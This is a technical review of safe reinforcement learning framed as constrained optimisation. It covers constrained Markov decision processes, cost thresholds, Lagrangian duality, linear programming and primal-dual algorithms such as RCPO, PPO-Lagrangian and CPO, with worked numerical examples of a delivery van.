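# Safe Reinforcement Learning as Constrained Optimisation: Primal-Dual Methods and the Fixed Threshold

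## Rewards, costs and thresholds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm low. Researchers often write this requirement as a constraint. They assign a cost to each harmful event, set a limit, or threshold, on the expected total cost, and search for the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. Primal-dual methods, a widely used family of algorithms, subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and adjust the penalty during training until the agent's behaviour meets the limit. The designer normally fixes the limit before training starts, so a user who later wants a different one has to train the agent again.

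Driving a self-driving delivery van can be modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent receives the state s, which describes the van's position and speed, the road ahead and the people nearby. The agent chooses an action a, which here combines steering and acceleration. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward r for its progress along the route. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. An episode is one complete run, from the depot to the end of the shift. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the van got there.

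The sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. Traffic varies from day to day, and the policy itself may choose at random, so the agent can only aim to maximise the expected return, J_r. Many algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. It also causes problems when there are costs, as the last part of this section explains.

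### The constrained problem

Suppose now that the van incurs a cost c = 1 whenever it passes too close to a cyclist or clips a kerb, and a cost of 0 at every other step. Adding up costs in the same way as rewards gives the cost return, J_c: the expected total cost of a policy, either summed over an episode or discounted over time. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more such cost functions and a threshold d for each. With a single cost, the problem is

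maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The formalism is much older than deep learning, but *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed it as the standard one for agents that must stay safe while they learn. They also released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space. By default, the simulator gives a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazardous area or knocking a fragile object. It does not supply the threshold, d. Ray and colleagues left d to the human designer and described it as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the algorithm does not learn.

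*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical limit of 25, with episodes of 1,000 steps, in the Goal and Button tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark of the same kind. With costs of 0 and 1, that limit allows an unsafe interaction on 2.5 per cent of steps, on average. Papers in this literature often call a policy "safe" if it only meets a limit of this kind.

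### A limit or a price

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer can include a penalty for unsafe behaviour in the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the suite, illustrates the difficulty with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, an agent that maximises reward will learn to drive recklessly.

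Suppose the van has two driving styles. The careful style earns 80 units of reward per episode with 10 unsafe events, and the fast style earns 120 with 50. With a fine of λ per event, the careful style is worth 80 − 10λ and the fast style 120 − 50λ, so the two are equal at λ = 1. A designer who guesses 0.9 gets a van with 50 events per episode, and a designer who guesses 1.1 gets one with 10. Neither could have predicted the number of events from the fine alone. If the company then doubles the reward for progress, the break-even fine also doubles, but a threshold of d = 25 events can stay the same because the danger has not changed.

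Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer cannot know, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that once harm falls below a certain level, reducing it further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. A threshold can be set at that level, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for more caution than is needed.

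They also object that even the right fixed penalty does not address safety during training. But they concede that the CMDP alone does not deliver safe training either, which weakens the case for constraints on this point. The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but not how an algorithm should behave before it finds one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that algorithms for limits on total cost usually aim for safety after convergence and only encourage it before then.

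The threshold also cannot correct a bad cost function. If the designer leaves blocking an ambulance out of the cost function, a policy can satisfy J_c ≤ d however often the van blocks one. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and they conjecture that a learned prohibition ("do not strike a human") will carry over between tasks better than a learned goal.

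The link between limit and price is the Lagrangian, a single objective that contains both:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much L falls for each unit of cost above d and how much it rises for each unit below d. To recover the constrained problem, we minimise L over λ ≥ 0 for each policy, then choose the policy with the largest minimum. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ drives L to minus infinity. If it respects the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r. The chosen policy is therefore the one with the highest J_r among those that meet the constraint.

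Wachi and colleagues note that when reward and cost use the same discount factor, the reward return minus λ times the cost return is itself the return of a single combined reward, r − λc. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore optimise the policy for any fixed λ, which leaves the problem of finding the right λ.

In the van's case the right λ is 1. The best policy under d = 25 uses the fast style in three episodes out of eight and the careful style in the rest, for an average of 25 events and a reward of 95. But at λ = 1 and d = 25, L equals 95 for the careful style, the fast style and every mixture of the two, so maximising L does not single out the best mixture. Duality theory, which developed around linear programming, gives the conditions under which such a λ exists, but does not ensure that an algorithm will find the mixture.

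### What an average leaves open

The van has 50 unsafe events in three of every eight episodes, yet it meets its limit of 25 because J_c is an expectation, and episodes with fewer events bring the average down. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most half of all episodes can reach twice the limit, and no stronger guarantee holds in general.

Whether limiting the average cost is enough depends on what the cost represents. It is reasonable for tyre wear, but a poor fit for an example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until it reaches a charger. Even if the car's average use is within that limit, it can run out of charge on some trips. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) shows the difference with a toy problem that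 has a budget of 0.5. One action always has a cost of 0.5, and the other has a random cost that averages 0.5. An algorithm for the expected constraint converges to the random-cost action, but the fixed-cost action is better if the episode ends as soon as the total cost exceeds the budget.

Wachi and colleagues sort the literature into seven forms of constraint. Some of them bound an expectation, either of the total cost or of the cost at each step. Others require the episode's total, or every single step's cost, to stay under its limit with probability one. The stricter forms usually cost reward. A hard budget per episode also changes what the agent has to know, since the right action now depends on how much it has already spent. The survey tracks this with a remaining budget η, which starts at d and follows

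η_{h+1} = (η_h − c_h) / γ,

where h counts the steps. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the formula is simple bookkeeping: subtract what the last step cost. An episode stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains, so a limit on a total becomes a limit on each step.

A limit on an expected count can also limit a probability, though conservatively. The chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer who wants that chance below 5 per cent can set d = 0.05 on the undiscounted count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on the same principle, for humanoid and flying robots, and finds that the guarantee is exact only without discounting. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed the bound by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. With or without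 discounting, a low probability of unsafe steps does not guarantee a low expected count. If one episode in a hundred contains fifty unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the expected count is 0.5, and the policy fails the test even though the chance of an unsafe episode is only 1 per cent.

Another gap is that the CMDP constrains the expected cost only from the start of the episode, so a policy may reach a crowded street and have a high expected cost from there onwards, as long as such moments are rare enough or follow low-cost ones. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require instead that the expected future cost stay under a bound after every history the policy can produce. In the standard problem, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but this is not always true under their requirement. In their counterexample, an agent starts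 in one of two places with equal probability and then reaches the same junction, where a risky action earns 1 and costs 1. The bound on future cost is 0 from the first starting place and 1 from the second. A policy that depends only on the current state must always refuse the risky action and earns nothing, while one that remembers the starting place can take it half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist, and they give an efficient method for policies with memory.

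Most of the algorithms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues nonetheless constrain the expected total cost. This constraint fits the Lagrangian and has the best-developed theory. It is also the least demanding for the agent to satisfy, so its safety guarantee is modest.

### Critics, and learning with or without a world to try things in

Neither J_r nor J_c is known in advance, so algorithms estimate them with critics. A critic is a learned function, nowadays usually a neural network, that predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action. The cost critic is

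Q_c(s, a) = expected discounted sum of costs after taking action a in state s and following π from then on,

and the reward critic Q_r is the same with rewards. Some critics take the state alone. Training relies on a consistency condition: the prediction now should equal the cost of this step plus γ times the prediction at the next step, and the algorithm adjusts the network to shrink the difference. It need not wait for an episode to finish. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the cost critic to divide state-action pairs into a safe region, where Q_c ≤ d, and an unsafe one. The same d applies there in training and in testing.

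Policy-gradient training uses critics to improve the policy, a neural network that maps each state to action probabilities. The agent runs the policy, and the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted for that state. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when the action turned out better than the policy's usual choice. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and collects new runs with the updated policy. In the constrained case, the algorithm compares reward minus λ times cost, so a larger λ makes high-cost actions less probable.

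All this describes online learning, in which the agent acts in the real or simulated world and sees the consequences. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of logged data and allows no new interaction. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual format as records of state, action, reward, cost and next state, collected by a behaviour policy that the learner does not know. This approach suits a hospital or a fleet of vans because training endangers nobody, but the policy can still cause harm once deployed. Critics misjudge out-of-distribution actions, which the logged data hardly covers. A learner that searches for high predicted reward and low predicted cost therefore tends to choose actions with overestimated reward or underestimated cost. An online agent would discover these errors by trying the actions, but in offline learning they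 remain until someone deploys the policy.

### Episodic and discounted budgets

People state limits per episode, such as 25 unsafe events in 1,000 steps, but critics predict discounted sums, which are on a different scale. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) state that the threshold must be on the same scale as J_c, but note that many tasks set it as an undiscounted total.

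*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion. If unsafe events occur at a steady rate ρ per step over an episode of N steps, the discounted threshold is

d = ρ (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ),

or roughly ρ / (1 − γ) for long episodes. The paper's own tasks allow a rate of 0.1 with γ = 0.99, which gives d = 10. For 25 events in 1,000 steps the rate is 0.025, and the episodic limit of 25 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5. Confusing the two is a serious mistake. An algorithm that holds the critic's discounted estimate to 25 permits a rate of one event every four steps, or 250 per episode.

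The conversion assumes that events are spread evenly over the episode, but a trained policy need not produce that pattern. If all 25 events fall in the first 25 steps, their discounted sum from the start is about 22. If they all fall in the last 25, it is about 0.001. Both episodes use exactly the permitted budget, yet the first far exceeds a discounted limit of 2.5 and the second uses almost none of it. A policy under a discounted limit can therefore lower its discounted sum by postponing harmful events, without reducing their number.

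An online learner can avoid the conversion by adding up the costs of each finished episode and adjusting λ to the total. This needs care when thousands of simulators run in parallel and the policy changes every few steps, because, as Lim and Yoo point out, a finished episode then mixes costs from several earlier policies. They instead estimate the current policy's cost from short segments that start at different points of the episode. An offline learner collects no new episodes, so it often has to rely on a critic. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) treats the gap between discounted and undiscounted cumulative cost as an error term to bound, and recommends a modest horizon with γ close to 1.

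## Linear programmes and multipliers, 1960s to 2005

Operations researchers could solve constrained Markov decision processes exactly long before deep learning, if they knew the transition probabilities. They used linear programming, which maximises a linear function of many variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the method to 1960, when d'Epenoux wrote the discounted Markov decision process as a linear programme, and De Ghellinck and Manne did the same for average reward per step. Derman added constraints in his 1970 textbook. Kallenberg gives the example of a firm managing its inventory, which minimises total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. The standard reference is now Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which covers the linear programme and the Lagrange multipliers obtained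 from it.

### The linear programme

J_r and J_c are awkward functions of the policy. Changing the action probabilities in one state changes how often the agent reaches every other state, so the probabilities multiply along each route. Both returns become linear if the unknowns are visits instead. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The reward return is then the sum of r(s, a) x(s, a) over all state-action pairs, and the cost return is the same sum with c in place of r. Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, built a general theory on this change of variables, which turns a problem about decisions over time into a static one about a convex set of measures.

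An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers need not be the occupancy measure of any policy, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. The linear programme therefore needs one flow constraint for each state. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes, gives the discounted programme with a cost constraint. For a reward to maximise, it is

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a)

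subject to

Σ_a x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there after taking a in s. The flow constraint equates the discounted visits to s′ with the discounted arrivals there, whether by starting in s′ or by moving to it. Adding the flow constraints over all states gives a total of 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, or 100 when γ = 0.99. The threshold d appears only on the right side of one inequality.

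A solution x gives a policy by simple division:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′).

This is the share of visits to s in which the agent takes a. If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches s, so its choice there makes no difference.

Suppose the delivery van comes to a junction where it can take the main road, for a reward of 5, or turn into a crowded street. In the street it can drive slowly, for a reward of 4, or fast, for a reward of 9 and a cost of 10. The episode then ends, so there is no need to discount. The flow constraints are x(main road) + x(turn) = 1 and x(slow) + x(fast) = x(turn). With d = 5, the cost constraint is 10 x(fast) ≤ 5, and the best solution is x(main road) = 0.5, x(turn) = 0.5, x(fast) = 0.5 and x(slow) = 0, with an expected reward of 7. The van should therefore turn into the street half the time and always drive fast there, since x(fast)/x(turn) = 0.5/0.5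 = 1.

The same division converts a mixture of whole policies into a single policy. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides between two policies. One takes the main road, but would drive slowly if it were in the street. The other turns into the street and drives fast. Averaging their action probabilities state by state would give a policy that drives fast on only half of its visits to the street, for a reward of 5.75. Averaging their occupancy measures and then dividing gives the correct policy, which always drives fast in the street, because only the second policy ever goes there.

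Kallenberg notes that discounted problems always have an optimal stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and not on the time. Problems with long-run averages may not have one. In an example from Kallenberg, an agent starts in place A with probability 1/4, in B with probability 3/16 and in C with probability 9/16. From A it moves to B or C, from C it can stay or move to B, and it never leaves B. It earns 1 for each step in B but may spend at most half its time there on average. Under a stationary policy that ever moves from C to B, the agent always ends up in B, which breaks the limit. Under one that never makes this move, it spends at most 7/16 of its time in B on average. The optimal policy moves from C to B with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, which raises the average to exactly 1/2. Kallenberg's general method solves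 a linear programme and then needs a list of every deterministic policy, and he calls it unattractive for practical problems. With 20 states and two actions in each, the list has more than a million entries.

Even the simpler discounted programme has a variable for every state-action pair and needs the full table of transition probabilities. A robot with 20 sensors that each distinguish ten levels has 10^20 possible states. Linear programming solves finite CMDPs with a known model, but Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) write in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it was unclear how to extend it to unknown models or to large or continuous state spaces. They give this as a main reason why CMDPs had not been popular in reinforcement learning.

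### Why optimal policies may have to randomise

Without a cost constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal. This is because a linear programme that has an optimum has one at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints other than x ≥ 0. With one flow constraint per state, each state that the agent visits has one positive variable, and hence one action. The cost constraint allows one more positive variable, so an optimal policy for a single threshold needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. For the van, that state is the junction.

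*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* extends the count to M constraints and infinitely many states, where randomisation needs to add at most M actions in total. A stationary policy may still randomise on every visit to the same state, perhaps infinitely often. The paper therefore constructs optimal policies that change over time and randomise only a limited number of times on any run, with the limit set by the number of constraints.

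Plotting each deterministic policy as a point, with its cost return on one axis and its reward return on the other, also shows why randomisation helps. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) recall in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* that, in a finite discounted problem, the attainable points are exactly the convex hull of the deterministic ones, meaning all their weighted averages. The best point under a cost limit often lies on an edge between two corners, and only a randomised policy can reach it.

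Some continuous problems don't require randomised policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give new proofs of a theorem by Feinberg and Piunovskiy for models in which no single state ever has positive probability. If every policy also ends the process in finite expected time, and does so uniformly enough, deterministic policies can achieve the same expected rewards and costs as randomised ones. For example, a van that starts at a uniformly random point in a loading bay could drive fast if that point is in the first three-eighths of the bay, and carefully otherwise. This rule is deterministic, but its expected reward and cost match those of a policy that randomly chooses to drive fast with probability three-eighths.

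Constraints also interfere with dynamic programming, the usual method for solving Markov decision processes. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end and relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whatever state it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that, with limits on expected long-run frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Because only the average has to stay within the limit, the right decision in a state can depend on what would have happened elsewhere. For the same reason, Kallenberg observes that generally no policy is optimal from every starting state, so the starting distribution p₀ has to be fixed first.

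### The dual

Pricing the cost makes dynamic programming usable again. Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. For a CMDP these are a number v(s) for each flow constraint and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the cost constraint. Adding each constraint to the objective with its multiplier gives

Σ r x − λ (Σ c x − d) + Σ_{s′} v(s′) [p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) − Σ_a x(s′, a)].

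The terms that contain a particular x(s, a) add up to x(s, a) times

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s).

If this quantity were positive for any pair, increasing x(s, a) would raise the whole expression without limit. To give a finite bound, v and λ must make it zero or negative everywhere. What is left over is the dual problem:

minimise Σ_s p₀(s) v(s) + λ d

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

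For a fixed λ, the smallest v that satisfies these inequalities is the best return obtainable from each state in an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. Dynamic programming can compute it. The dual problem is therefore to choose λ ≥ 0 to minimise

g(λ) = max_π [J_r(π) − λ J_c(π)] + λ d.

Here, λ is chosen first and the policy is the best response to it. This reverses the order in the constrained problem, where the policy was chosen first and λ then penalised any violation.

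A problem with a single decision shows how the two compare. The agent chooses a speed once, and the episode ends:

| Speed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 40 |
| Fast | 10 | 100 |

Take d = 20. At λ = 0.05, the three speeds are worth 4, 6 and 5 after the charge for cost, so g(0.05) = 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 7. At λ = 0.2, slow is the best speed and g(0.2) = 8. The minimum of g is 6, at λ = 0.1, where slow and medium are both worth 4.

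Each value of g is an upper limit on the reward of any policy that stays within the threshold. If J_c(π) ≤ d, then −λ(J_c(π) − d) is zero or positive, so J_r(π) is at most L(π, λ), which is at most g(λ). The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper limits and the best constrained reward. In the example, the gap is zero because an even mix of slow and medium has cost 20 and reward 6.

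The duality gap is zero in every finite CMDP that has at least one policy within its limit. Written in terms of occupancy measures, the CMDP is a linear programme, and a linear programme with a finite optimum has the same optimal value as its dual. This result requires randomised policies. At d = 20, an agent restricted to a single speed could earn only 4, since medium and fast both exceed the limit, while the dual value would still be 6. No choice of λ could close this gap of 2.

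The result needs further assumptions when the state space is infinite. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) gives conditions under which the two linear programmes still have equal values for countably infinite state spaces. Later work, covered below with the convergence proofs, extends the zero duality gap to much more general classes of policy.

### Slater's condition

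Many of these later results assume Slater's condition, which holds when some policy π̂ has J_c(π̂) strictly below d. Liu (2023), in *Primal-Dual Algorithms for Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, defines the Slater constant as the largest margin below d that any policy can achieve, and treats it as a measure of how hard the problem is.

Finite CMDPs do not need the condition for a zero gap, but they need it to keep the multiplier within bounds. Let λ* be a value of λ that minimises g. Since g(λ*) equals the best constrained reward, V*, and is at least as large as L(π̂, λ*), it follows that

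V* ≥ J_r(π̂) + λ* (d − J_c(π̂)), and so λ* ≤ (V* − J_r(π̂)) / (d − J_c(π̂)).

With d = 20 and slow as π̂, the right side is (6 − 4)/20 = 0.1, which happens to be the exact multiplier. With d = 0, slow is the only policy within the limit, and it has no margin. Every λ from 0.1 upwards then gives g(λ) = 4, so the duality gap is still zero, but there is no largest optimal multiplier and no finite search range contains them all. Liu's algorithms search between 0 and an upper limit U, which must exceed the optimal multiplier, so a small margin can require a large U.

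### The reward available at each threshold

So far d has been fixed. Let V*(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with J_c ≤ d. V*(d) never falls as d rises, because every policy that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one.

It is also concave, so successive increases of the same size in the limit bring equal or smaller gains. Suppose a random draw before each episode selects an optimal policy for threshold d₁ with probability α and an optimal policy for d₂ otherwise. This mixture's expected cost is at most αd₁ + (1 − α)d₂, and its expected reward is αV*(d₁) + (1 − α)V*(d₂). The best policy at the intermediate threshold must earn at least as much, so the curve never falls below the straight line between any two of its points.

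The multiplier is the slope of this curve. Because the duality gap is zero, V*(d) is the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of

max_π [J_r(π) − λ J_c(π)] + λ d.

The first term does not depend on d, so for each λ this is a straight line in d with slope λ. All the lines lie on or above V*, and the line for λ* touches it at the chosen threshold. For any other threshold d′, therefore,

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ* (d′ − d).

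Where the curve has a well-defined slope, λ* equals that slope. Economists call λ* a shadow price. It is the reward the designer would gain per unit of extra cost allowed, for a small increase in the limit.

For the three speeds, V*(d) consists of three straight pieces.

| Threshold d | V*(d) | λ* | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 40 | 4 + 0.1d | 0.1 | Mix of slow and medium |
| Between 40 and 100 | 8 + (d − 40)/30 | 1/30 | Mix of medium and fast |
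| Above 100 | 10 | 0 | Fast |

Raising the limit from 20 to 21 adds 0.1 to the reward, and raising it from 60 to 61 adds 1/30. Above 100 the limit no longer restricts the agent, and the multiplier λ falls to zero. The curve of reward against the limit has a kink at 40, where any λ between 1/30 and 0.1 is optimal. Every λ strictly inside that range makes medium the single best choice.

Away from the kinks, λ* alone does not determine the policy, as in the van example. At d = 20 and λ = 0.1, the Lagrangian equals 6 for slow, medium and any mix of the two, so medium alone scores as well as the even mix even though its cost is twice the limit. Slow maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 0.101, giving a cost of 0, while medium maximises it at λ = 0.099, giving a cost of 40.

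The multiplier also gives little information about the threshold. It is 0.1 at d = 10, where the agent should choose medium a quarter of the time, and again at d = 30, where it should choose medium three-quarters of the time. This report later discusses what this means for a user who changes the threshold after training.

The best deterministic policy under a constraint may not be optimal for any multiplier. Suppose the agent has a fourth speed, steady, with a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 20. If the agent may not randomise, steady is the best choice at d = 20. But with a multiplier of λ, steady has a penalised reward of 5.5 − 20λ, while slow and medium average 6 − 20λ, so at least one of those two is better for every λ. This happens because steady's point lies below the line that joins slow and medium.

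### Learning the policy and the multiplier together

The dual leads to a method that needs no linear programme. One guesses λ, solves the ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc, and measures the cost of the resulting policy, then raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it if below. Solving a full decision problem for each guess would be slow, and an agent without a model could do so only by trial and error. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, proposed learning the policy and λ at the same time.

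In an actor-critic algorithm, the policy, called the actor, learns alongside a critic. Konda and Borkar had already analysed such algorithms for unconstrained problems. In *Actor-critic--type learning algorithms for markov decision processes* (1999), they studied how to learn a policy from simulated transitions when two sets of estimates change at different speeds. With a fast critic and a slow actor, the policy is nearly constant while the critic learns to evaluate it, and the critic's estimates are nearly correct when the policy changes. The constrained algorithm adds the multiplier as a further unknown, on a slower time scale than the policy and its critic. After step k, the rule for the multiplier takes the form

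λ ← max(0, λ + b_k (c_k − d)),

where c_k is the cost of that step and b_k is a small step size. Borkar worked with long-run averages, so d here limits the average cost per step.

The policy and the multiplier λ change at different speeds because their step sizes shrink at different rates. Suppose the policy's step size shrinks as 1/k^0.6 and the multiplier's as 1/k, where k is the step number. After a million steps, the policy's step size is about 250 times larger, and the ratio keeps growing. The policy can therefore get close to the best response to the current λ before λ changes much. Both step sizes must also shrink slowly enough for the algorithm to correct a bad start, yet fast enough for the noise in individual steps to average out.

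Changing λ also changes the best policy, and with it the reward and cost. The update rule above can ignore this effect because of the envelope theorem, which Borkar's analysis takes from mathematical economics. When a policy is already the best response to λ, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the maximum. The slope of g at λ is therefore d − J_c(π_λ), where π_λ is the best response, and the agent can estimate it from observed costs alone. Moving λ against this slope gives the update rule.

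The slope does not exist at a tie. In the three-speed example with d = 20, an agent that always switches immediately to the best response drives slowly when λ is just above 0.1. Its cost is then 20 below the limit, so λ falls. When λ is just below 0.1, the agent drives at medium speed, its cost is 20 above the limit, and λ rises by the same amount per step. The multiplier settles near its correct value, but the agent keeps switching between the two speeds. Over a long run it spends about half its time at each, so its average behaviour is the optimal mix, although its policy at any moment has a cost of either 0 or 40.

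Borkar's algorithm kept a separate table entry for each state, which limited it to small problems. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, replaced the tables with functions that have far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. He presented the method as the first actor-critic algorithm of this kind for problems with discounted costs and several inequality constraints. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed a version for long-run average costs.

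## The primal-dual loop in deep reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2026

Borkar and Bhatnagar had worked out how to update a policy, a critic and a multiplier together. Deep reinforcement learning researchers kept this method but used neural networks for the policy and the critics, which let them train robots with many joints and agents whose only input is camera images.

### One pass through the loop

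In its basic form, a primal-dual algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Collect episodes. The agent runs the current policy and records every state, action, reward and cost.
2. Fit the critics. The algorithm trains one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, then computes a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each recorded action.
3. Improve the policy. With λ held fixed, the algorithm makes actions with a high A_r − λA_c more probable.
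4. Update the multiplier: λ ← [λ + η(J_c − d)]₊. Here J_c is the average cost of the collected episodes, η is a step size, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The threshold d appears only in the last step, so it influences the policy only by changing λ. The Lagrangian also contains the term λd, but this is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on step 3. Given the same data and the same λ, an agent with a limit of 10 and an agent with a limit of 50 would make the same policy update.

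*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives typical settings for simulated robots. Training lasts 10 million steps, in batches of 20,000, so the multiplier λ changes 500 times. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, each estimate of J_c averages only 20 episodes. λ starts at 0.001, so the policy first learns to pursue reward with almost no penalty for cost, and has to unlearn some of that behaviour as λ rises.

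Off-policy algorithms also learn from earlier policies' experience, stored in a replay buffer, so they need fewer new episodes. In the usual off-policy version, as Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) describe it in *SGPC*, step 4 compares d with the cost critic's prediction instead of the measured cost. An error in that critic then affects both the policy and the multiplier.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian

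Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) is an early deep version of the loop, designed for constraints that a critic cannot learn directly, such as a limit on a robot's average motor torque. Discounted sums satisfy the consistency condition used to train critics, but averages over an episode generally do not. RCPO therefore trains a single critic on the discounted sum of r − λc and uses it only to guide the policy. It updates the multiplier using the constraint itself, measured on complete episodes. As in Borkar's algorithm, the critic learns fastest and the multiplier slowest.

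This substitution can fail if lowering the discounted cost does not lead to a policy that meets the real constraint. Tessler and colleagues assume that it does, and prove under that assumption that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit. The assumption is plausible for torque, because a robot that applies no torque satisfies both versions of the constraint.

The RCPO experiments used six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25 per cent, and compared RCPO with fixed penalties. A fixed penalty transferred poorly between tasks. With λ = 0.1, the swimming robot still used 32.8 per cent torque, while the two-legged "half cheetah" used 13.9 per cent and earned a reward of −0.4, so it had practically stopped moving. RCPO adjusted λ for each robot and ended with torque between 15.2 and 26.7 per cent, slightly above the limit in three of the six cases. The half cheetah earned a reward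 of 1,547 with RCPO.

On the walking robot, however, RCPO did badly. Training with no penalty already kept torque within the limit, at 24.6 per cent, and earned a reward of 3,364. RCPO reached 25.2 per cent torque and a reward of only 592. Evidently, a moving multiplier can fail to find a good policy even when one exists within the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues introduced with Safety Gym, became the standard baseline. It applies the loop to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy. PPO computes the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability under the policy that collected the data. In a common setting, the objective stops improving once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one. PPO-Lagrangian uses the same rule, but whether an action counts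 as good or bad depends on both reward and λ-weighted cost. Some Lagrangian methods also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ to prevent a large multiplier from causing very large changes to the network.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that calculates a new multiplier at every policy update, without using the previous one. CPO is designed to keep each policy within the cost limit during training, whereas the primal-dual loop is designed to meet the limit eventually.

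CPO searches for the next policy in a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy in which predictions based on existing data should be reliable. Let Δ be the change to the network's parameters, g the gradient of the reward return and a the gradient of the cost return. The algorithm approximately solves

maximise gᵀΔ

subject to J_c + aᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region. The dual of this problem has only two variables, one for each constraint, even if the network has thousands of parameters. The best step is proportional to H⁻¹(g − νa), where ν is the dual variable for cost. When no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost within d, CPO takes the step that reduces cost fastest, regardless of reward.

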